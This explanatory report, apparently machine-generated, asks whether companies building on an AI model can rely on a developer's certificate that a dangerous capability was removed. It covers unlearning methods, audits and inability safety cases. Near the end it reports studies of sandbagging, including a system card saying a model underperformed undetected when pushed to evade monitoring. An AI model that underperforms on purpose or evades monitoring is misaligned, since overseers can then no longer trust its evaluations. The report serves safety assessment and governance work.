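# How far companies can rely on an AI developer's certification that a model lacks a dangerous capability

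## What it means to certify that a model lacks a capability

Developers of large language models publish statements about what their models can and cannot do. A developer might state, for instance, that its model has no useful knowledge of biological weapons or no skill at breaking into computer networks. Other companies build products on the model and rely on the statement because they rarely have the means to check it. How far they can rely on it is partly a technical question of what anyone can establish about a model, and partly a legal question of who bears the loss if the statement was wrong or if making it true damaged something else.

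In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model, and a downstream builder is a company that builds and ships a product on another company's model. A certificate is any formal statement that a model lacks a capability, made so that others can rely on it.

### The supply chain and the hospital laboratory

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain from an AI developer to the people its model affects. The developer trains the model, and one or more companies adapt it to a particular use. A user, often an institution with its own legal duties, then uses the product, and a recipient feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. The developer knows its model's limits and failure modes but not what people will do with it. The user knows what the product is for but may never hear of those limits, some of which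 the developer withholds for commercial reasons. The adapting company is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Reed and colleagues call this company the "deployer", but in the EU's AI Act the deployer is the professional user, and the adapting company normally counts as the "provider" of an AI system. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) adds that companies that modify a model may be unable to identify the risks of their own changes if they know too little about the original model, and that the developer is unlikely to foresee every change.

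Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant to hospital microbiology laboratories, where staff grow and identify bacteria from patients' samples. It picks an open-weight model, one whose weights (the billions of numbers set by training) others may download, run and change. The developer states in its documentation that it has removed the model's knowledge of bioweapons. The company then modifies the model in ordinary ways. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on laboratory manuals, quantizes it (stores each weight in 4 bits) so that the assistant runs on a modest server inside the hospital, and adds a search tool. Some months later, a technician asks how to handle a culture that she suspects is *Brucella*, a bacterium that laboratory workers can catch by breathing it in. The assistant answers that she can work on the open bench, but this work should be done in a safety cabinet.

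The original model may never have had the correct safety information. Removing weapons knowledge may have removed safety knowledge too, compression may have garbled it, or the search tool may have retrieved a bad page. People inside the laboratory can't tell which of these happened.

The company had relied on a system card, which a developer publishes for everyone to describe a model's tests and safeguards. A contract warranty would have protected it better. A warranty is a promise to a particular customer that a stated fact is true, and the customer can claim money if it isn't. Companies that build on open-weight models often have no warranty, since common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply software "as is". An auditor's report comes from an outside firm and covers only the version the firm tested and the questions it was hired to answer.

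The flat statement in the invented system card is also bolder than what leading developers wrote about their strongest models in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific background who wanted such weapons. It also quotes OpenAI as saying it had decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

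### Four claims that sound alike

"This model lacks bioweapons knowledge" can rest on quite different facts, and what a builder gets depends on which.

The developer may have used data filtering, which means keeping the relevant text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this openly, at a modest scale. They used a list of keywords to flag documents touching on hazardous biology. Their stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set, while a milder version used a classifier to keep some of them in the last stage of training. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On a test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)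 reports a similar pattern for filters that remove single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents.

If the developer filtered the training data well, the model's weights hold no dangerous knowledge that someone could later recover, but the model may still be able to use such knowledge when given it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well once the relevant passage was in the prompt, and a search tool can put it there. Developers have also disclosed little about their filtering. Several frontier developers had mentioned it by the time of that work, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result.

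Unlearning starts from a finished model that did learn the material, and changes the weights until the model no longer shows it. Like filtering, it is meant to leave no knowledge to extract, even if a user gets round the model's refusals (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). It also takes very little compute. *RA²* (2026), a paper on a rival method, gives a training time of about a minute and a half on one GPU for the standard technique on a 7-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues needed a day and a half on 80 GPUs just to run their filter, before any training. A developer that wants to claim that an existing model lacks a capability will therefore usually use unlearning.

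Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the ability in place. It can therefore give assurance about how the model behaves in ordinary use, but not about what it could do. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream company that overrides that training by modifying the model. A company could do this without intending to.

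Finally, the developer may run filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that filters leave the weights unchanged. The promise therefore applies only to the developer's service, for as long as the developer runs it, and doesn't cover companies that download the weights.

The hospital laboratory company downloaded its model and trained it further, so refusals and outer filters offer little protection. The certificate is useful to the company only as a claim about the weights.

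### How unlearning works

The developer begins with two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what should go, the retain set examples of what should stay. Further training then adjusts the weights to bring down a single number, the loss, which adds up two kinds of failure:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is high while the model still processes the forget set in a useful way. The retain loss is high when the model's processing of the retain set has drifted from the original. The weight α controls how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Raising α makes the method disturb the retain set less, but probably also makes the forgetting less thorough.

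Li and colleagues introduced what has become one of the most widely used methods of this type, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers from which the later layers work out what should come next. RMU scrambles those activations for hazardous text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks a layer, and draws one random direction **u**, which stays fixed throughout. For a hazardous text of $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss is the average squared distance between each token's activation and the single point $c\mathbf{u}$, where the number c sets how far out that point lies:

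$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\right]$$

For harmless text the retain loss is the distance from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\|^2\right]$$

As RMU training proceeds, the model's internal representations of hazardous text move towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text's content, while those of harmless text stay much as before. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves every token of that text to one point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model must give them both the same occupation, or none.

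The results depend on the choice of texts as well as the formula. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers and used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared a retain set of biology texts but didn't use it because RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common. Nothing in the loss therefore specifically protected ordinary microbiology, and in their results the model got worse at introductory virology as well as the hazardous material. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attributes this kind of damage to the vocabulary and internal representations that benign and hazardous science share.

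### What a successful removal looks like on paper

The usual evidence is a pair of test scores. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 3,668 questions. Because a public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Li and colleagues had one check on whether scores on these questions reflect knowledge of the more dangerous material. They had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and a model scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

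Guessing gives 25%, so that is the target. The other test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects from law to physics, and there the target is no change at all. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) treats this pairing as the conventional evaluation. Li and colleagues reported these results for RMU, in per cent of questions answered correctly:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
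| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B's biology score fell by 32.5 points and its general-knowledge score by one. The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on the same model either left most of the hazardous-knowledge score intact or severely lowered the general-knowledge score. The starting scores need some discounting, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a test-taker who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions.

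### Suppressed or removed

A model would score near 25% if the knowledge were gone from its weights, but also if the knowledge were still there and the model no longer produced it in answer to test questions. Definitions of unlearning differ on whether this difference matters.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines the ideal by what the model outputs. For any query x and any item k on the list of things to forget,

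$$\Pr[y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x; \mathcal{M}'] \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{with } C(\mathcal{M}') \approx C(\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of answers that reveal k, ε is a small tolerance, and C is the model's capability in everything else. This condition would be a strong guarantee if anyone could establish it for every query. But a model that only suppresses the knowledge, keeping it intact and never expressing it, would also satisfy the condition.

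Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word unlearning for something stricter. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. The unlearned model Θ′ should be close to indistinguishable from a model that the developer had trained from scratch without F:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

The difference becomes practical when a builder changes the model. If the weights really are what they would have been without F, then fine-tuning or compressing them leads wherever it would have led from a model that never saw F. Somebody could still teach it the material, but would have to teach it from the beginning. A limit on what the model answers today implies nothing of the kind. (Yoon and colleagues do allow the distance to be one between behaviours, and in that case the inference fails again.)

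By this standard they class RMU as obfuscation, and WMDP as a measure of suppression. Li and colleagues partly concede the point. They trained simple classifiers on the unlearned models' activations to see whether the answers could still be recovered, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But they write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes just three layers. They also exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, arguing that a developer that keeps its weights private can always unlearn just before serving the model. That claim does not cover the hospital laboratory company, with its downloaded copy and its manuals.

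A further difficulty with weapons knowledge is that no exact F exists. Yoon and colleagues note that someone has to decide whether the target is only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, which they regard as a policy choice. Whether the safe handling of *Brucella* counts as bioweapons knowledge is also a policy choice. In the invented case, the developer made that choice, possibly without noticing, when it picked the papers for its forget set.

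The evidence so far leans towards the view that unlearning suppresses a capability rather than removes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning as a way to suppress particular abilities that has proved hard to make robust in open-weight models. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression.

### Whether anyone certifies removal as such

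Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues mention, sets up a formal certification regime for self-driving vehicles. There seems to be nothing comparable for the removal of a capability from an AI model. The closest thing in the research literature is a mathematical proof. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that disabling a circuit, a small working part of a network, removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a defined region, including untested ones. Their demonstrations range from toy networks to a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. But a bounded region of inputs is much narrower than a subject like bioweapons in a commercial model, and Shkabrii and colleagues still describe formal guarantees for large language models as elusive. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*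 (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the opaque mechanisms by which the model took in the unwanted material, which make it hard to show that the material has gone.

In practice, a certificate of removal records what the developer changed and what somebody tested. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, also limits the result to the components that were tested. In the hospital laboratory case, the untested components include the fine-tuned weights, their 4-bit version and the search tool.

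## Four views on how far a downstream builder may rely on the certificate

Someone must still be responsible for the parts of a product that the developer never tested. Advocacy groups that campaigned over the EU's AI Act want developers held responsible for what they certify, so that builders can rely on it. Developers mostly expect builders to run their own tests. A group of evaluation and governance researchers would let builders rely on a claim once an independent party has checked it and recorded the conditions under which it holds. Some critics of unlearning think a certificate that a capability has been removed deserves little weight, whoever signs it, because dangerous skills consist largely of harmless knowledge.

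The arguments in the policy documents are mostly about general-purpose AI as a whole, that is, models that many companies adapt to many uses. Applying them to a certificate that a model lacks one capability goes slightly beyond their scope.

### The developer should stand behind its claim

The AI Now Institute (2023), an American research organisation, argued that developers must answer for the data they use and the design choices they make, and should not be able to shed that responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer". One technical reason it gave is that companies that build applications cannot effectively mitigate risks that come from the underlying model. If the law regulates only the applications, the developer profits from them and carries none of the responsibility.

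This argument fits a certificate of removal well. An expert judging one would want to see the forget set, the retain set, the method and the original model. The developer has all of these, while the hospital laboratory company has only the unlearned model. The original model is probably the most useful of them, because the developer could ask both models the technician's question about *Brucella* and see within minutes whether the removal had changed the answer. Mozilla (2022) argued more generally, during the debate on the AI Act, that companies that adapt a model may be unable to document it properly without access to the trained model, its design specifications or its original training data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of side effects from the family of methods that includes RMU, recommends documenting and reviewing the forget set, the retain set and the target concept before deployment.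 Nobody outside the developer can do that review unless the developer shares them.

In a civil-society letter, the Future of Life Institute (2022) pointed out that only a handful of well-funded companies develop such systems, while a single system can underlie several hundred products. Any fault in the system recurs in all of those products, so a developer that finds it spares hundreds of builders the same search.

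Contracts, by contrast, have tended to shift liability to the builder. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) reviewed developers' terms of use and found that many included indemnity clauses, under which the builder compensates the developer if someone brings a claim. Anthropic's clause was the broadest at the time, covering essentially any claim related to a business's access to the model, even if the business had kept to the terms. Developers may have changed their terms since then, but the review's explanation that most builders are small and can't negotiate still seems plausible. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a European advocacy group, wanted regulators to examine such terms and stop providers from using them to exclude all responsibility.

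A court may soon consider how far a developer is responsible for its public statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that the company's public statements about AI safety were misleading. The plaintiff is a state rather than a company that built on the model.

Even the groups on this side of the argument don't ask developers to answer for everything. The Future of Life Institute's letter calls for shared responsibility, according to each party's control, resources and capabilities. Mozilla adds that the original provider can't test adequately without knowing how others will use the model. These concessions leave the developer with a narrower duty to answer for the truth of what it stated about the model it shipped. That would help a builder whose supplier had left the weapons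 knowledge in place. It would less clearly help the hospital laboratory company, because the certificate there may be true. The developer removed the knowledge it promised to remove, but also removed the safety advice in the process.

### The builder should test for itself

Developers argue the opposite in their own documents. In its model card for Llama 4, an open-weight family from 2025, Meta asks builders to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications of the model" before they deploy anything. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records this clause in *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*. Its *System-Level Protections Recommendation* records another clause, in which Meta states that Llama 4 is not designed to be deployed in isolation and belongs inside a larger system with additional protections.

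The card does describe Meta's own testing. ConductAtlas' *Red Teaming and Critical Risk Evaluation* reproduces a passage on recurring exercises in which testers try to provoke harmful output, especially about weapons-related materials, child safety and cyberattacks. The passage describes what Meta looked for but contains no statement that Llama 4 lacks dangerous capabilities in any of these areas, so a builder can't treat it as a certificate.

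Meta is more precise about images. According to *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the company tested image understanding with up to five input images, and a builder that wants to use more must do additional testing and handle the risks itself. Builders can work with a limit like that, and a certificate of removal could state one too, for instance that the claim holds only for the released weights at full precision, without further training or a search tool.

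The open-weight releases of 2026 follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is licensed under Apache 2.0, and NVIDIA's page for the model states that integrating it into a system requires additional testing on data specific to the use. In August, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for autonomous tasks, also under Apache 2.0, which makes the recipient responsible for deciding whether the model is appropriate to use. NVIDIA (2026) also offers Muse Glimmer, but states that the model was built to a third party's requirements and links to Meta's card, so a builder who gets the model from NVIDIA is still responsible for that decision under Meta's licence.

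A card can also stay in use after the model it describes has been modified. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the page for a Muse Glimmer derivative called Optime-30B reproduces Meta's card for the original. Reed and colleagues note that several companies may adapt a model one after another, and a builder at the end of that chain could easily be reading about a model two or three versions back.

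Disclaimers are weak evidence about who ought to test, since the party that benefits from them wrote them. A better argument for the same conclusion starts from *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on offensive cyber capability. It treats capability as a property of the whole system, including the harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. If that is right, the model's provider can't be the only party with a duty to assess capability. The paper draws on Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who would allocate responsibility according to who has control in fact, even where a contract states otherwise.

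In the hospital laboratory case, the developer didn't choose the manuals, the 4-bit format or the pages the search tool can reach. Even an honest certificate about the weights has little to do with what the assistant can answer once a search tool supplies the text, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed. But allocating responsibility by factual control doesn't always favour developers. The builder has no control over the forget set, so a contract that makes it responsible for the forget set's effects is also a fiction. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites work by Chen that deals with this by increasing the provider's duty to disclose as the builder's control falls.

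Some European policy work also gives the builder a leading role. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers it useful to give one actor, such as the system provider, primary responsibility before a product goes on sale, so that companies don't duplicate each other's compliance work. In the hospital laboratory case, the system provider would be the builder. After the sale, CERRE wants everyone in the chain to cooperate and share information. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* discusses compliance and liability for modified models under the heading "federated compliance".

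How convincing all this is depends on what the builder would be testing for. The hospital laboratory company can pay a microbiologist to check the assistant's advice on the organisms its customers handle, and it knows those organisms better than the developer does. Testing for the absence of weapons knowledge takes specialists, questions that their writers often keep secret, and skill in elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A company with twenty employees won't have these. The builder should therefore test whether the product is fit for its use, but "test it yourself" is poor advice about the capability certified as absent.

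### An independent party should check the claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the fullest proposal for outside checks, though its 48 authors don't all endorse every claim in it. It defines frontier AI auditing as work in which third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means finding out whether a particular statement is true, which is what a builder wants to know about a certificate.

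They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one component correctly and still misjudge the risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. An auditor may examine the flagship model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, or examine a well-guarded public interface when the weights behind it are easy to steal. The other two matter more to builders: the system may change after the audit, through something as small as a new tool or a looser filter, and components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software chains a model's answers into a long series of actions.

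The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the authors' own loose estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
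| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, the training data and internal decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
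| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the top two levels infeasible at the time of writing, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

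Their sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit is that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is close to a certificate that a capability is missing. But an auditor at this level can miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, and these may well include knowledge that unlearning has suppressed rather than removed. The level of audit available in January is therefore weakest at establishing whether an "unlearned" model still has the capability, which is what a buyer most wants to know.

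AAL-2 would help more, because the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model), and confirms that the model being tested is the one the developer deploys. For greater assurance, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need access to weights and activations, or permission to modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can check whether supposedly removed knowledge comes back. A claim of data filtering is harder to check, because below AAL-3 the auditor sees only portions of the training data.

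Developers have reason to worry about giving auditors this much access. The proposal would let auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. It would also use "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. Members of these teams see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The test environment should also hide the auditor's questions from the developer, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them.

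Each certification would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. It would also state which changes count as material. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. But fine-tuning on laboratory manuals and compression to 4 bits would count by any sensible standard, so the hospital laboratory company's certificate would have lapsed before the company sold any assistants.

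For builders whose models do qualify, audits are attractive largely for economic reasons. Few could spend $600,000 on checking one supplier, but if 300 companies building on the same model shared the cost of an audit at that price, each would pay $2,000. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit would help a builder show that it took reasonable care and would give its insurer some evidence for judging risk. They argue that without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost.

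All of this depends on the auditor's independence. The proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and bars payment that depends on the result. It describes these rules as insufficient, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. It therefore also calls for ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company, and for an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. It also warns, drawing on financial auditing, that the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when auditors promise much less. Builders could easily make the same mistake about an AAL-1 report.

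The proposal also leaves many builders out. It covers models within about a year of the state of the art and focuses on those with private weights, so only part of it applies to open-weight models. It doesn't cover audits of companies that only integrate a model into a product, although the authors say that high-risk uses will need separate assessments. They also say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer and assessed models at a single point in time. The authors count a review of an Anthropic risk report by the evaluation organisation METR among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so the idea is not limited to models with private weights.

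The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, supports a milder version. It considers outside assessments useful "where appropriate" to complement internal work. Assessors may repeat the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum would give them only the minimum information necessary, while protecting training data and weights. That is hard to reconcile with the access that Brundage and colleagues want, and the training data and weights are the evidence for a claim about removal. Still, the Forum rightly wants reviewers to consider whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. It also warns that safety arguments often treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

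### Clean removal may be impossible

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a dangerous capability can be removed from a model at all, in which case an auditor would have no removal to confirm. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand how insecure code fails, and that understanding would also help an attacker. A doctor's knowledge of which drugs interact badly could be used to harm a patient as well as protect one. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately helps people with bad intentions as well as everyone else. On this view, dangerous capabilities are not separate from useful ones, so a developer cannot remove only the dangerous ones.

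The critics have a second argument, about inference. Suppose that facts A and B together imply C:

$$A \wedge B \Rightarrow C$$

A model that knows A and B and can reason can work out C, even if the developer has completely removed C. To keep C out of reach, the developer has three options. It can remove A or B, and lose everything else that depends on them. It can damage the model's ability to reason, which nobody wants. Or it can try to teach the model to reason normally except where A and B meet. The critics doubt that the last option can work, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and this would be a very odd one. The likely result is either a shallow patch that users can get around or broader damage to the model.

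The laboratory case shows how this can go wrong for a builder. *Brucella* infects people who breathe it in, and ordinary handling of a culture can put droplets into the air. Together, these facts imply that the technician should work in a safety cabinet. A developer that removed the first fact as pathogen knowledge may have had no objection to that conclusion, but the model can no longer infer it.

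The critics allow that unlearning may work for isolated facts, such as a private person's address, from which little else follows. Advocates of removal build on this concession. They argue that a developer should try to remove information rather than broad abilities, and that some dangerous information is very hard to rediscover from general knowledge. If it were gone from the weights, even a model that reasons well would lack it. To test whether it is gone, they propose taking a set of unrelated facts that should all have been removed, retraining the model on some of them, and asking it about the rest. Learning one fact shouldn't help with another, so if the model's answers on the rest improve, the information was still there. Existing methods have mostly failed this test on facts that models learned in their original training, but the advocates don't conclude that removal is impossible.

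They suggest several routes. A developer could leave the information out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with encouraging results. Researchers might learn enough about how models store facts to reverse the process. Or a developer could train the model on so many false versions of a dangerous fact that it can't identify the true one. That last idea should alarm anyone building a laboratory assistant, because their product would contain the false versions too.

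The inference argument shows that a model can rebuild some dangerous skills from harmless knowledge, but not that it can rebuild all of them. Whether it can rebuild a particular skill depends on how many steps are needed, whether any step requires a detail that can't be worked out, and how well the model reasons. A small model on a hospital server may be unable to fill a gap that a frontier model would fill easily. Advocates of removal accept that some abilities can't be removed robustly, and that there will be more of these as models improve. A certificate of removal might therefore be reasonable for a weak model but worthless for a strong one.

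Researchers who work on unlearning take a more moderate position. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), they warn against the idea that a low score on one forget-set measure "certifies safe removal". They want developers to report the useful abilities lost along with the knowledge removed, test under realistic changes after deployment, and keep records that others can audit. *Forgetting That Sticks* says that people who rely on unlearning for safety certification need to know that existing methods fail under 4-bit compression.

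If the critics are right, a builder should give the certificate little weight and also treat it as a warning. Where dangerous and useful knowledge can't be separated, either the dangerous knowledge is still in the model or some useful knowledge has been removed. A company in a neighbouring field should therefore check whether the model has lost knowledge the company needs.

### Five questions that divide the views

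1. What does a passed test show? Relying on the developer's word makes sense only if the developer had good grounds for giving it. Auditors face the same problem, since many of them would use similar tests.
2. Does the removal last when a builder fine-tunes or compresses the model? If it does, a certificate for the original weights is still worth something in the product. If it doesn't, the builder needs new evidence after every such change.
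3. What else does the model lose? The critics of unlearning expect the damage to be worst in fields close to the dangerous one. If developers can keep it small, much of the practical force of their objection goes.
4. Who can find that damage before it hurts anyone? The developer can compare the model before and after removal, while the builder knows what the product is for. An outside auditor might have both kinds of information, but only if both companies cooperate.
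5. Who pays if nobody found it? A disclaimer may settle this between the developer and the builder, or a court may refuse to enforce it. The technician who worked on the open bench signed neither company's terms.

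## What a passed test shows about a missing capability

A model passes a test for a dangerous capability by failing its tasks. The developer infers from this failure that the model lacks the capability, and a company that relies on the certification relies on that inference. The inference is sound only if the tasks represent the real activity, the testers drew out the most the model can do, the model wasn't underperforming, and nobody later finds a better way to use it. If any of these assumptions is false, a model can have the capability and still pass.

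### Inability arguments

Engineers in dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the claim that a system is not capable of some harm "even absent any safeguards". A control argument is only that the safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but consistently won't. Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled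 them out.

Their template for cyberattacks shows how much a developer has to establish to make such an argument. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks, such as exercises in breaking into a system set up for the purpose. If the model can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's level on these, the developer concludes that it couldn't do so in a real attack either. This conclusion depends on the exercises representing the real task, a claim the template requires the developer to state and support. The developer must also list "defeaters", ways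 the argument could be wrong.

The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference may be less reliable for an unlearned model, because its developer trained it to fail on text resembling the forget set, and a harder question may not resemble that text. Goemans and colleagues would have the developer monitor how people use the model after release for new kinds of attack, which no one can list in advance. A developer of open-weight models can do little of this monitoring because it can't see what happens to the copies.

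Goemans and colleagues write that their template for an inability argument does not guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can be direct or indirect. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) accepts either consistent failure on manipulation tests or the lack of a prerequisite, such as strategic planning, as evidence that a model cannot manipulate people. Comparison with a stronger model is also indirect evidence. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

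Indirect evidence that a model lacks a capability doesn't depend on testers finding the right question. A developer that filtered its training data has some evidence of this kind, since a model is unlikely to have learned what wasn't in the data. But a developer that uses unlearning to remove bioweapons knowledge tries to preserve the model's general biology knowledge and ability to reason. Those are prerequisites for the capability, so the developer can't argue that the prerequisites are missing and has to depend almost entirely on tests in which the model failed to show the capability.

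### How hard the testers tried

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind staff try to misuse a model on harmless substitutes for the real task. Shah and colleagues caution that outsiders could succeed where the staff fail, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. When Google DeepMind tests safeguards, it compensates for this by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

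Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat failed attempts. The software around a model can change the results considerably even if the weights stay the same. A test score therefore depends partly on the testers' hours, tools and skills, and a certificate that gives the score without describing these leaves out much of what a company building on the model needs to know.

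The assumption that the model performed as well as it could is also hard to check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some built to hide abilities, and a second team tried to identify which ones. In the first phase, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' activations, but misjudged four of the five. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors based on activations vary from model to model and generalise poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

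In all these cases, people had built or instructed the models to underperform. The results show that testers can miss underperformance, but not that commercial models do it unprompted. However, an unlearned model will do badly on the usual questions without any deliberate underperformance if training has only suppressed the knowledge and left it in the weights.

The assumption about later techniques matters more when a model's weights are public. A company that serves a model from its own computers can test it again when someone publishes a new method, and withdraw it if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that no one can effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. The certificate for an open model is therefore partly a forecast of what others will invent while copies remain in use.

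### What zero successes can rule out

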